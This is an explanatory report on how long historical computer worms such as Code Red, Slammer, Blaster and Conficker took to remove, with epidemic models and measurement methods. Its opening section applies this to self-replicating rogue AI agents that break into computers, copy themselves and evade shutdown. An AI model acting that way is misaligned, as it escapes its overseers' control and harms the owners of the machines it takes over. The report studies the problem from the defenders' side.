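# How long computer worms take to remove, and what that implies for removing self-replicating AI agents

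## What counts as cleaning up a worm, and how it is measured

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Worms have circulated on the internet since the late 1980s, and researchers have measured how fast people remove them since about 2001. Those measurements are now relevant to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use software on their own, because some agents can copy themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describe laboratory experiments in which agents broke into other computers and started new copies of themselves there. In October 2026, CBS News reported a warning from researchers at the AI company Anthropic that small models could do this on smart televisions and household appliances (*"AI worms" may soon be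 able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*).

If self-replicating AI agents had spread through ordinary home and office computers, how long would it take to remove them, and would they come back?

Worms are the nearest measured precedent for self-replicating AI agents. A worm outbreak consists of many independent copies, running on machines whose owners mostly don't know they are infected, and no one person can switch them all off. Defenders would face much the same problem with a population of rogue agents (AI systems that act and keep themselves running outside the control of anyone entitled to stop them). If the agents ran on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no company could cut off their access to it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes this as "no single off switch". Unlike most worms, an agent can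 also change its methods when defenders respond, so the worm record is probably a better guide to the defenders' side of the problem than to the attackers'.

### Contained, cleaned or gone

Cleaning up a worm can mean containment, remediation or eradication. If a worm infects a laptop, unplugging the network cable contains it. The worm can no longer spread from the laptop or receive commands from its controller, but it is still on the disk. Remediation means removing the infection and closing the way it got in, for example by wiping the laptop and installing the security update it lacked before reconnecting it. Eradication is much harder, because it means that no working copy is left anywhere, including on other laptops, servers, backup disks and forgotten USB sticks.

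People often mix these words up. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from the US standards agency NIST, uses "eradication" for the work on a single machine. That usage is unhelpful for an outbreak, since a company can clean every machine it owns while the worm keeps spreading elsewhere. The guide does make clear that containment alone is not enough, because a contained program can keep damaging the machine it is on. For example, a program might periodically contact another computer and overwrite the hard drive when the connection fails.

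Reinfection, the infection of a machine that had already been cleaned, can happen in several ways, most obviously through a security hole that nobody closed. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues infected seven household and office devices with Mirai, a worm that targets devices such as cameras and routers. Mirai lacks persistence, the ability to survive a restart, so switching the devices off and on stopped it. When the researchers reconnected the devices with nothing else changed, six of the seven caught Mirai again, after average times of between 2 and 47 minutes.

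A stolen password or key is harder to spot, because the rebuilt machine can be fully up to date. If the worm has copied an administrator's password, it can log back in until someone changes that password. Infected neighbouring machines and backups can also reinfect the rebuilt machine. NIST warns that restoring a backup can restore the malware with it, and that an infected USB stick can go unused for years and then infect the next computer someone plugs it into.

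Finally, the operator may regain contact. Many worms build a botnet, a group of infected machines that take orders from one operator, and defenders often fight a botnet by cutting that link. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, point out that the machines then wait for the operator to restore it. They describe the effort against one botnet, GameoverZeus, as closer to a tug of war than a takedown. An operator who regains contact can update the surviving copies and use them to try to reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned.

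### When an infection dies out

Whether cleaning ever finishes depends on a race between two rates, and the simplest model of that race is one line long:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here I is the number of infected machines at time t, N is the number of vulnerable machines, infected or not, and dI/dt is how fast I is changing. The growth rate β is the rate at which each infected machine infects others while uninfected targets are plentiful. The removal rate γ is the fraction of infected machines cleaned per unit of time. The factor (1 − I/N) is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected, included because attacking an already infected machine adds no new infection. Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible, because a cleaned machine can be infected again immediately.

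Taking I outside the bracket gives dI/dt = I(β − γ − βI/N). If γ is larger than β, the bracket is negative whatever the value of I, so the infection shrinks until it is gone. If β is larger, the bracket is positive while I is small and the infection grows. It stops growing when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

I/N = 1 − γ/β

A worm that spreads at β = 0.2 per day, against defenders who clean at γ = 0.05 per day, settles at 75% of vulnerable machines. Doubling the cleaning rate to 0.1 lowers that to 50%. Doubling it again to 0.2 reaches the threshold, and any faster rate eliminates the worm. Even a large cleanup leaves a permanent infection if it stays below the threshold, and defenders have to keep cleaning indefinitely. Containment helps by lowering β. If β drops below γ, the worm dies out and the cleanup can end.

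An infection above the threshold could, in principle, die out by chance. Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013) analysed a version of the model in which infections and recoveries happen at random, in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*. Above the threshold, the typical time to extinction grows exponentially with N. With even a few thousand vulnerable machines and β well above γ, that time is too long to rely on.

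The outlook is much better if cleaning a machine also makes it immune, as installing the right update does for a worm with only one way in. The SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered) describes this case. If S is the number of vulnerable machines that are not infected, the equations are dS/dt = −βSI/N and dI/dt = βSI/N − γI. S never increases, and once S/N falls below γ/β, the number of infected machines can only shrink. Every outbreak therefore ends, however fast the worm spreads and however slow the cleanup is.

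Real worms fall somewhere between the two. Asghari and colleagues tried the immune model on Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in 2008, and it fit reasonably well. They rejected it anyway, partly because they knew that reinfection had been a serious problem for some companies. The reasonable fit therefore did not show that cleaned machines stayed clean. They instead described the decline with a plain exponential curve, in which the infected population shrinks by a fixed percentage each period.

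### Half-life and the last copy

That exponential curve is what remains of either model when nothing new is infected. The equation shrinks to dI/dt = −γI, and its solution is I(t) = I₀e^(−γt), where I₀ is the number of infected machines at the start. Setting I(t) to half of I₀ gives the half-life, the time in which the infected population halves:

half-life = ln 2/γ = 0.693/γ

Setting I(t) to 1 gives the time until about one copy is left:

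time to last copy = ln(I₀)/γ

With a removal rate of γ = 0.1 per day and a million infected machines, the half-life is about 7 days, and reaching the last copy takes about 138 days, or twenty half-lives. Starting from a thousand machines, it takes 69 days. Because an outbreak a thousand times smaller still takes half as long, the removal rate matters much more than the initial size. An early report that half the machines are clean is also weak evidence that the cleanup is almost finished.

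If the worm is still infecting machines, cleanup takes longer, about ln(I₀)/(γ − β). With β at 0.08, the million-machine cleanup in the example takes nearly two years instead of four and a half months, even though the defenders work at the same rate.

Both formulas give a typical time, but chance has a large effect on when the last infections disappear. Brightwell and colleagues show that the actual extinction time varies around the typical one by an amount of order 1/(γ − β). The variation follows a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, with a long tail of late extinctions. Under this distribution, the million-machine cleanup with no new infections ends between about day 125 and day 175 in 95% of cases. When β is close to γ, the number of remaining infections rises and falls for a long time before reaching zero. In the paper's plots of Ebola, smallpox and polio, smooth curves also fit the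 final stages poorly.

A more serious weakness is that the formulas apply one removal rate to every machine. In practice, defenders can see and reach only some of the infected machines, a share called coverage. If coverage is 95% and a million machines are infected, the number falls to about 50,000 and stays there until owners replace the hardware or clean it for reasons of their own. The share of affected machines still infected after the main cleanup has ended is called the residual infection, and here it is 5%. For an outbreak like that, ln(I₀)/γ is only a lower limit on the removal time, which may be much longer.

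### Counting infected machines

To estimate γ somebody has to count infected machines repeatedly, and most of them belong to strangers.

One way to count infected machines is to record their attempts to reach the worm's operator. Computers in a botnet regularly contact certain internet addresses for instructions. If defenders work out which addresses and take legal control of them, they can put their own server there, called a sinkhole, which logs each machine that connects and keeps it from reaching its operator. A sinkhole can cover most of a botnet every day, but Asghari and colleagues list what the Conficker sinkholes missed, including machines behind firewalls that blocked the outgoing connection and everything that happened while the sinkhole itself was down, once for several weeks. Threatpost adds that security products may put the sinkhole's own address on a blocklist, which keeps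 the infected machines behind those products out of the count.

Worms that search for victims at random also send traffic to internet addresses that no computer uses. Researchers watch ranges of these addresses, where nearly any traffic is suspicious. They also run decoy machines that appear vulnerable and record which computers attack them. Neither method is much use against a worm that picks its targets from a stolen list of addresses.

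In the Mirai study, the number of infections found depended heavily on the method. Çetin and colleagues looked for infected home customers of a European internet provider by monitoring about 300,000 unused addresses, running decoys on 738 addresses, and using the daily lists of infected machines that the non-profit Shadowserver sends to network operators. The unused addresses picked up around 150 infected customer addresses a day. The decoys and the Shadowserver lists each picked up about a tenth as many. The provider acted only on the Shadowserver lists, so its coverage on a given day was perhaps 10%.

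A clean-up tool runs on the machine itself, so it can record each infection it finds. Microsoft distributes one with Windows updates. Counting this way avoids guessing from network traffic, but it misses machines that no longer get updates, such as those where Conficker switched Windows updates off. The two methods can give very different totals. According to Threatpost, the security company Arbor estimated that the Blaster worm of 2003 had infected 800,000 machines, and Microsoft later reported 8 million.

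### Why an internet address is not a machine

Sinkholes, unused ranges and decoys all record internet (IP) addresses, which causes most of the difficulty in counting infected machines. Many providers periodically give each customer a new address, so one infected computer appears in the logs as several. Asghari and colleagues note that German customers typically got a new address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep one for months. Counting distinct addresses over a week would therefore greatly overstate the number of infected machines in Germany. The Conficker sinkhole logged 120 million addresses in 2013, but the same researchers estimated that just under a million machines were still infected after six years.

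Address sharing, by contrast, makes the count too low. A household or office usually has one public address for all its devices, and some providers put many customers behind a single address, so ten infected machines can look like one. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their analysis because they concluded that sharing was too common there.

Counting over short periods reduces double counting, but it misses machines that are switched off, and the number of infected machines online rises and falls with the working day. Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, avoid this problem by using data on how long each network lets customers keep an address. If customers keep an address for time d and the observation lasts for time T, one machine will appear under about (d + T)/d addresses. When addresses change daily, a machine observed for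 a week will appear under about eight, because the week usually starts and ends partway through an address's life. A count of 8,000 addresses would then mean roughly 1,000 machines. Over 28 days, their full method was 69% more accurate for Mirai than the best earlier technique. It doesn't account for shared addresses, so that error remains.

A removal rate can be right even when the counts behind it are wrong. If a sinkhole always records one infected machine in five, the total is wrong by a factor of five, but the half-life is right because the error cancels when one count is divided by another. Asghari and colleagues relied on this when they used hourly counts that they knew were too low. The rate becomes wrong when the share of machines recorded changes. Conficker infections in China seemed to plunge in late 2010, but the researchers found hints that the machines had moved to a newer type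 of internet address that the sinkhole could not detect.

A machine that drops out of the logs may be clean, but it may also be switched off, behind a new firewall, or back under the control of the worm's operator and no longer contacting the sinkhole. Some internet providers also place infected customers in a walled garden, a restricted network where they stay until the problem is dealt with. A machine there disappears from outside measurements whether or not anyone has cleaned it. Scanning directly for infected machines does not solve this, because a scan also misses machines that are switched off, and NIST advises repeating it.

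Çetin and colleagues measured cleanup over 14 days, then watched for another 21. If a customer reappeared as infected during those 21 days, they counted that customer as never cleaned. Thirty-four customers, or 15%, reappeared, and without the extra three weeks the study would have counted them as cleaned. Some may have been clean for a few days before Mirai reinfected them, but the data cannot distinguish those cases from machines that had been infected all along.

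## Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, 2001 to 2004

Code Red, Slammer and Blaster were among the first worms whose spread and decline researchers followed across the whole internet. All three got in through holes in Microsoft software. Microsoft had released a patch, an update that closes the hole, at least three weeks before each outbreak, so how long the worms lasted depended largely on how quickly people installed the patches.

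### Code Red

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. The first version, from 12 July 2001, spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. A version that fixed this appeared on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. Many of these machines were probably office desktops, because the number infected rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell as people went home. The researchers therefore suspected that the users didn't know their computers were running a web server. Such users had little reason to install a web server patch.

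Restarting an infected computer removed Code Red completely. The worm existed only in working memory, which empties when a computer restarts, and it never saved a copy of itself to disk. The faulty web server was on the disk, however, and it loaded again with the same hole every time the computer started. In the terms of the SIS and SIR models, a restart made a machine susceptible again, and only the patch made it immune. (Mirai, which also lacked persistence, behaved the same way years later.)

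A restarted machine did not stay clean for long. Each infected computer tried about 11 random addresses per second, so 359,000 of them made about 4 million attempts per second. The internet's standard address system has about 4.3 billion addresses, so each address received an attempt roughly every 18 minutes. Moore and colleagues report that on 19 July the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

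Code Red's author programmed it to spread until the 19th of each month, then flood the White House website with traffic, and go dormant after the 28th. At midnight on 20 July nearly all copies stopped spreading, but the worm kept spreading from some computers that had the wrong date. Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, points out that one such computer was enough to restart the outbreak on 1 August, when computers with correct clocks would spread the worm again.

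By the end of 1 August, about 275,000 addresses were spreading Code Red, 77% of the July total. News outlets had covered the worm heavily in the meantime and predicted its return.

Moore and colleagues also measured patching directly. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they picked 10,000 of the originally infected addresses at random and tested whether the web server there had the patch. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day. The patched share was 32% when the worm came back and rose to 64% within four weeks, which still left more than a third of the machines open to infection.

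Patching also varied a lot between countries. On 14 August the patched share was 66% in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. The researchers blamed poor communication of warnings outside the English-speaking world. These percentages cover only addresses that responded to the test, and at some home internet providers most did not, so the survey is less informative about home users.

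On 4 August 2001 an unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began using the same security hole as Code Red. It saved itself to disk, so it survived restarts, and it displaced Code Red from the machines it infected. CodeRedII's author had set it to stop on 1 October 2001. Paxson found that after it stopped, the original Code Red came back on its usual monthly schedule, and it was still circulating more than two years after its release.

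### Slammer

Slammer spread in minutes rather than the hours Code Red had taken. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. At its fastest, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. The whole worm fitted into a single packet of data that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The traffic overloaded networks, grounded flights and put cash machines out of service.

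A patch had existed for six months, but many servers lacked it, and neglect was only part of the reason. Kristoff's *Remembering SQL Slammer* reports that the patch caused problems on some working systems and that Microsoft issued and then withdrew several replacements.

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking port 1434, the numbered channel that Slammer used. This relieved the networks, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the number of infections, because Slammer had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, since little important traffic used that port. If it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Defenders could also find infected machines by the heavy traffic they sent. Moore and colleagues argue that if Slammer had stopped sending after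 ten minutes, many of those machines might never have been found.

Like Code Red, Slammer lived only in memory, and any restart removed it. Yet it remained visible for at least eight years. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, puts the number of addresses sending traffic to Slammer's port at 20,000 to 30,000 a day in 2003 and 2004. In November 2003, ten months after the outbreak, Tancsa (2003) complained on a security mailing list that the number of sources was flat or even rising slightly. On 8 March 2011, the security company Kaspersky still recorded Slammer packets from 711 computers in almost 50 countries, as it reported in Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?*

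The worm could last that long because infected machines kept reinfecting one another. In 2003 each infected machine sent about 4,000 packets per second on average. If the 711 machines of 2011 did the same, they would have tried any given address about every 25 minutes, nearly as often as Code Red's 359,000 machines did. Port filters would have protected some servers, but at that rate an unpatched server open to the internet could restart every night and still spend most of its time infected.

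In March 2011, most of the remaining infections disappeared within days. Kaspersky's count fell from 711 machines on 8 March to 296 on 12 March. *Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) reports that the number of sources detected by a separate network of volunteers' firewalls fell from 151 on 9 March to 30 on 12 March. Nobody established why. Kaspersky considered the earthquake in Japan, that month's Microsoft updates and filtering by a large internet provider, but found that none of them fitted the pattern across countries. The previous October, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects the firewall data, had urged volunteers to contact the owners of infected machines. Shortt hoped this had helped, but such an effort would more naturally produce a gradual decline than a sudden one five months later.

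March 2011 is also the last reliable sighting of Slammer, because two independent monitoring networks agreed and their counts continued a record that went back to the outbreak. Later reports are harder to interpret:

- Chindipha and Irwin (2017), in *An analysis on the re-emergence of SQL Slammer worm*, found that traffic to two South African monitors increased between 2014 and 2016, and argued that it matched Slammer.
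- The security company Check Point reported renewed attacks in late 2016, but one of its managers told SC Media that it had seen attempts to spread and not the worm itself.
- Ullrich counted about 50 sources a day in November 2016. After removing known research scanners, 28 addresses were left on one day's list, and Ullrich did not know whether any of them were really infected.

Because a Slammer packet needs no reply, anyone can send one with a false return address. The 2016 traffic may have come from surviving infections, but it doesn't prove there were any.

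Slammer had probably disappeared by 2023. In *Slammer* (APNIC, 2023), John Kristoff describes recording traffic at about 300 widely scattered systems for several weeks without receiving a single Slammer packet. One infected machine sending 4,000 packets per second would hit one of 300 random addresses about once an hour, so weeks without a packet are strong evidence that the worm was gone. An infected server could still have been missed, because flaws in Slammer's random number generator kept each copy from reaching some addresses, and some networks still had filters from 2003 that could have blocked its packets.

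### Blaster

Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003, 26 days after Microsoft released the patch. It attacked Windows itself, so home computers were vulnerable too, and it ran again whenever an infected machine restarted.

Researchers tracked it by monitoring a block of about 16 million unused addresses. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes. The monitor recorded a peak of nearly 15,000 infected addresses in one hour and about 106,000 in one day. The hourly count began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, and for about four days it halved roughly every 12 hours.

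That is a removal rate of about 1.4 per day. At that rate, the formula for the time to the last copy, ln(I₀)/γ, predicts that an outbreak of 106,000 machines would end in just over eight days. Instead, the decline levelled off, and a year later the monitor was still recording up to 4,100 infected addresses a day, about 4% of the peak. Two years after the outbreak, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*.

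Much of the fast early decline may have been containment, since machines also dropped out of the count when someone unplugged them or a network operator blocked them.

The machines infected in 2004 were also mostly different from those infected in 2003. Almost none of the addresses matched, but providers could have given customers new ones, so the researchers compared whole blocks of 65,536 neighbouring addresses. They found that 37% of the 2004 addresses were in blocks where they had seen no infection during the outbreak, and concluded that Blaster had moved to new machines as owners cleaned or switched off the old ones. A residual infection of 4% can therefore persist while owners clean many machines and the worm infects others. The researchers also thought that many owners either didn't know their machines were infected or didn't care enough to act.

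In January 2004 Microsoft released a tool that removed Blaster and installed the patch. Microsoft's figure of 8 million infected machines came from this tool, yet the monitor's counts barely changed that month. This may be because the tool mostly cleaned machines the monitor couldn't detect. During the outbreak, neither the monitor nor the volunteers' firewalls recorded infection attempts from nearly 95% of the networks on the internet.

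A change in default settings may have done more in the long run. Microsoft's second major update to Windows XP, in 2004, turned on the built-in firewall by default, which protected even people who had never heard of Blaster. eWeek reports that Microsoft found little Blaster on machines with the update, and Kristoff dates the decline in remotely exploitable Windows machines to the period when the update became standard.

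### Welchia, a worm that installed patches

On 18 August 2003, a week after Blaster appeared, someone released Welchia, also known as Nachi, a worm apparently meant as a cure. It entered through the same hole as Blaster, then downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch. According to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*, too many computers fetching the patch at once could bring down a large company's network.

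In September, Welchia got into the US State Department's unclassified network. Staff shut down the connection between Washington and its embassies and consulates while they assessed the damage. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) reports that the shutdown lasted nine hours and stopped consular officers from running background checks on visa applicants. The checking system held more than 12.8 million records and had no immediate backup, according to CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*. According to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a department spokeswoman denied that the worm had infected that system. If she was right, the quarantine caused the outage. Staff had found an unknown program spreading through their network and could not safely assume it was harmless.

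It is unclear how many machines Welchia patched. It can't have caused Blaster's steep decline, which began a week before Welchia existed. The number of addresses sending Blaster-like traffic rose when Welchia appeared, and Paxson notes that most of the infections people took for Blaster were Welchia. Blaster itself was still spreading a year later.

A second version followed in early 2004. It could enter through four holes, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*. It patched only the one that Blaster used, and only on some versions of Windows, so a machine it had patched could still be attacked through the other three. It also deleted files left by another worm, MyDoom. Paxson thought automatic patching was worth pursuing but called the idea of automatically generated antiworms "as crazy as it sounds". That judgement is relevant to proposals for AI agents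 that would hunt down other agents.

### The patching curve

The most detailed early measurement of patching comes from OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many web servers use. Its developers announced a serious hole on 30 July 2002. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, assembled a list of 891 affected servers and tested them repeatedly over the following weeks. Administrators fixed 16% of the servers within a day, but less than a third within two weeks. After three weeks patching had almost stopped. The curve that Rescorla fitted to the first month was

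V = 36e^(−0.11t) + 60

where V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable after t days. The first term has a half-life of 0.693/0.11, or about six days, so the administrators who responded to the announcement did so quickly. The 60 is a floor: the curve never falls below 60% vulnerable, however long one waits.

On 13 September a worm called Slapper began exploiting the hole, which prompted a second wave of patching. That wave levelled off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable. News of the worm travelled through the same channels as the original warning, so Rescorla doubts that most of the late patchers had missed that warning. More likely they were waiting to see whether anyone would exploit the hole. Waiting can be reasonable when patches sometimes break working systems, as the SQL Server patch did.

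Patching against Code Red followed a similar pattern. It was slow in late July and jumped when the worm returned, but 36% of machines were still unpatched afterwards. Donelan (2004), writing on a mailing list for network operators, called this pattern the "40/40 rule", in which about 40% of vulnerable machines get the patch before an attack and another 40% after it, largely regardless of the publicity. The remaining 20% or so get it much later or never.

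A disproportionate share of the long tail is machines that nobody looks after. Before Slapper appeared, administrators had fixed about 70% of the servers that were already running the latest version of OpenSSL, and none of those running the oldest versions. Large hosting companies also fixed a larger share of their servers than people who ran only a few. After 27 days, 15% of the servers at the hosting company Verio were still vulnerable, compared with 71% in networks with four or fewer servers in the sample.

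Sometimes the response to a new worm also removes some of the lingering infections from an old one. Someone re-released CodeRedII in 2003 with a new stop date, and Paxson found that Blaster's arrival that August led to 80% of the CodeRedII infections being cleaned up. Presumably many owners updated Windows because of Blaster and closed the two-year-old hole at the same time.

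## Conficker, 2008 to the present

Conficker, a Windows worm, appeared in November 2008 and infected several million computers. By April 2009, defenders had cut most of them off from the worm's authors, who soon abandoned it. Cleaning the computers took far longer, and nearly a million were still infected in 2014. Because the authors had stopped updating the worm, its decline mostly reflects how quickly owners, administrators and internet providers removed it. Few other worm cleanups have such a long and undisturbed record.

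### How Conficker spread

The first version of Conficker infected computers through a security hole in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch on 23 October 2008, outside its usual monthly schedule because attackers were already using the hole. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that on 20 November, four weeks after the patch, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were contacting one research monitor, barely more than the usual background from older worms. By nine the next morning, the number had risen to 115,000 an hour. In January 2009, one security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

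A second version, released on 29 December, could spread without the hole, so even fully patched computers could catch it. It guessed weak passwords, such as "123456", to get into shared folders on other computers, and it copied itself to USB drives. Many cleanups failed because people saved their files to a USB drive, cleaned the computer, and reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in. Companies could reinfect whole networks this way.

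Conficker also made itself hard to remove. It turned off automatic Windows updates, disabled popular antivirus programs and blocked the websites of security companies. A later version blocked safe mode, a stripped-down way of starting Windows for repairs, and checked every second for removal tools to shut down. In March 2009 the antivirus company BitDefender put its removal tool on a new website that Conficker did not yet block, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of documents about the worm. But owners had to know their computers were infected before they would look for the tool, and many noticed nothing because Conficker used so little of a computer's capacity.

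### Cutting the worm off from its authors

Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 domain names (such as example.com) and tried to connect to them. The worm's creators could calculate the same list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. Researchers soon worked out the calculation and could produce each day's list in advance, but to keep the creators out, they had to control every name on it.

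An earlier attempt at this had failed. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the domain names that the Srizbi spam botnet was going to contact. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford the registrations, and the operators took the botnet back. The defence against Conficker began almost as precariously. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money.

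In February 2009, a larger coalition took over the work and became known as the Conficker Working Group. It included Microsoft, security researchers, the registries that manage domain endings such as .com, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system. ICANN waived its fees, and the group pointed the names at sinkholes. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it held every name that Conficker would use for the next ten days.

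Conficker's creators responded within weeks. A new version, which the group called Conficker C, would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over at least 110 domain endings. Most of these endings belonged to individual countries, so the group had less than a month to persuade more than a hundred national registries to help. Nearly all agreed, although some would not block names without a court order. Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale, because the worm's creators could add names and registries much more easily than the defenders could cover them.

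Meanwhile, Conficker's authors still had to get the new version onto computers that were using the old list of 250 names. Some computers fetched it on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register names it should have held, and more computers updated. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another, and blames mostly human error by volunteers, many of whom had full-time jobs. At 250 names a day, the group needed at least 12,000 names between 12 February and the end of March. It missed at most about one in 4,000, but that was enough to let the authors back in. In all, nearly a million computers moved to Conficker C.

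A missed name would have mattered less with Conficker C, because each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so one name would have reached about 1% of the computers. But Conficker C could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, without any domain names. In April 2009 Conficker's creators used this route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software, in the last update they are known to have sent. Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people paid for the fake software, at $50 to $100 each.

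Conficker accepted only code signed with its creators' private key, so the defenders could use their sinkholes to log infected computers but not to remove the worm. Someone had to clean each computer separately, and the Working Group had no power to make anyone do so. Its members considered the blocking a success, but those who saw cleanup as one of the goals described that part of the work with phrases such as "absolute failure". The group had no cleanup team until about April 2009, and its contacts with internet providers depended largely on personal connections.

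The number of internet addresses with Conficker C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, a half-life of about five months, while the older versions levelled off at about 6 million addresses. Reinfection probably explains much of the difference. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, analysed how each version was spreading and found no attacks by Conficker C (which Microsoft calls D), only existing infections. A computer cleaned of Conficker C therefore could not catch it again from another computer. Some of the apparent decline may also be due to lost coverage, since some national registries stopped blocking domain names for this version.

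### How fast the infected population shrank

Asghari and colleagues studied sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. To compare 62 countries, they divided each country's average number of infected addresses per hour by its number of broadband subscribers. They discarded the 10% of weekly values that differed most from those of the surrounding two months, because most of the sudden drops came from sinkholes that had stopped working.

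The countries followed a similar course, with a rapid rise, a plateau and a slow decline. The researchers described it with a curve in two parts:

before the peak: bots(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

after the peak: bots(t) = He^(−γ(t − t_P))

The first part is logistic growth. The number of infections grows exponentially at first, at rate r, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling K. The midpoint of the rise is t₀. The second part starts at the peak, at time t_P and height H, after which the number falls by a fixed percentage each week. The curve explained at least 95% of the variation in every country.

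Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. No outside event seems to have started the decline. The patches were much older, and the first arrests connected with the fake antivirus software did not come until mid-2011. The researchers think Conficker had run out of vulnerable computers, and that some companies may have got reinfection under control.

The median rate of decline was 0.009 per week, or 37% a year. Using the half-life formula, 0.693/γ, the rates work out as follows:

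| Countries | Decline per week | Decline per year | Half-life | Left after 195 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 0.005 | 23% | 2.7 years | 38% |
| Median | 0.009 | 37% | 1.5 years | 17% |
| Fastest | over 0.013 | over 50% | under 1 year | about 7% or less |

The last column, which covers the time from the late-2010 peak to the end of the data, provides a rough check on the study. Batchelder and colleagues cite a Working Group estimate of seven million infected computers at the peak, and 17% of that is 1.2 million. Asghari and colleagues put the number in 2014 at just under a million, which is close given how uncertain both counts are.

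The Conficker curve kept falling, though very slowly, whereas Rescorla's patching curve for OpenSSL flattened out with 60% of servers still vulnerable. At an exponential decline of 0.009 per week, going from a million infected computers to the last one would take ln(1,000,000)/0.009, or about 1,535 weeks, until around 2044.

These rates also understate how fast people cleaned infected computers, because new infections offset some of the cleaning. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was infecting 50,000 computers a day, some of them for a second time. If that was still about right when the total levelled off near six million later that year, owners must have been cleaning about 50,000 a day. That is 0.8% of the infected computers per day, which would give a half-life of only 12 weeks if there were no new infections. The estimate is crude because it combines figures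 from different months and treats addresses as computers. Still, it suggests that people were cleaning computers several times faster at the plateau than the later decline would imply.

### National anti-botnet centres

Several governments and industry groups set up national anti-botnet centres to speed up cleanup. Germany's centre, Botfrei, opened in 2010. It identified infected computers, had internet providers notify the customers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues compared seven countries that had such centres (Australia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) with the other countries in their sample.

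The centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew or declined. Countries with centres tended to have low peaks, but so did similar wealthy countries without them. A statistical test comparing the rates of decline gave p = 0.54, meaning that if the centres made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 54% of the time. With only seven countries in one group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit but would probably have detected a very large one.

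The data ruled out one possible reason, that the centres worked mainly with internet providers while the infections were elsewhere, such as in company networks. In 2010, home internet providers accounted for 89% of the infections in Germany and 64% in Japan, the lowest share of the seven countries.

Another possibility was that nobody acted on the data. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker lists to providers. The providers may have decided that a worm without an operator was not worth the cost of contacting customers. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come before the centre opened.

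Notifying customers did not always work either. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored the warnings and that others were infected again soon after cleaning their computers. The providers also could not hand out a removal tool themselves because of licensing rules, so they had to send customers to various websites.

Some evidence suggests that internet providers can help remove infections. In the Netherlands, where the two largest providers ran their own programmes, the share of infections that were in home networks fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, because those networks were cleaned up faster than others. Finland has had a national system for notifying owners since 2005, and its infection rates stayed low for years. The researchers credit Finland's sustained effort, although the country may also have benefited from other advantages of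 wealthy countries.

Differences in wealth and software piracy explained much more of the variation in outbreak size between countries than the centres did. At the peak, the infected share of broadband subscribers ranged from 0.01% in some countries to over 1% in others. Part of this variation came from how many people used Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable versions. After adjusting for that, piracy and a general index of digital development accounted for 78% of the remaining variation. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their copy.

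To explain why cleanup was faster in some countries than in others, the researchers tested whether people were getting rid of Conficker by replacing old computers. Conficker's decline correlated only weakly (0.26) with the decline of Windows XP and Vista. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than those versions of Windows, so the owners of infected computers were slower than average to upgrade. Some of the infected machines may have been forgotten equipment with no regular user to notify.

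### Reinfection inside companies

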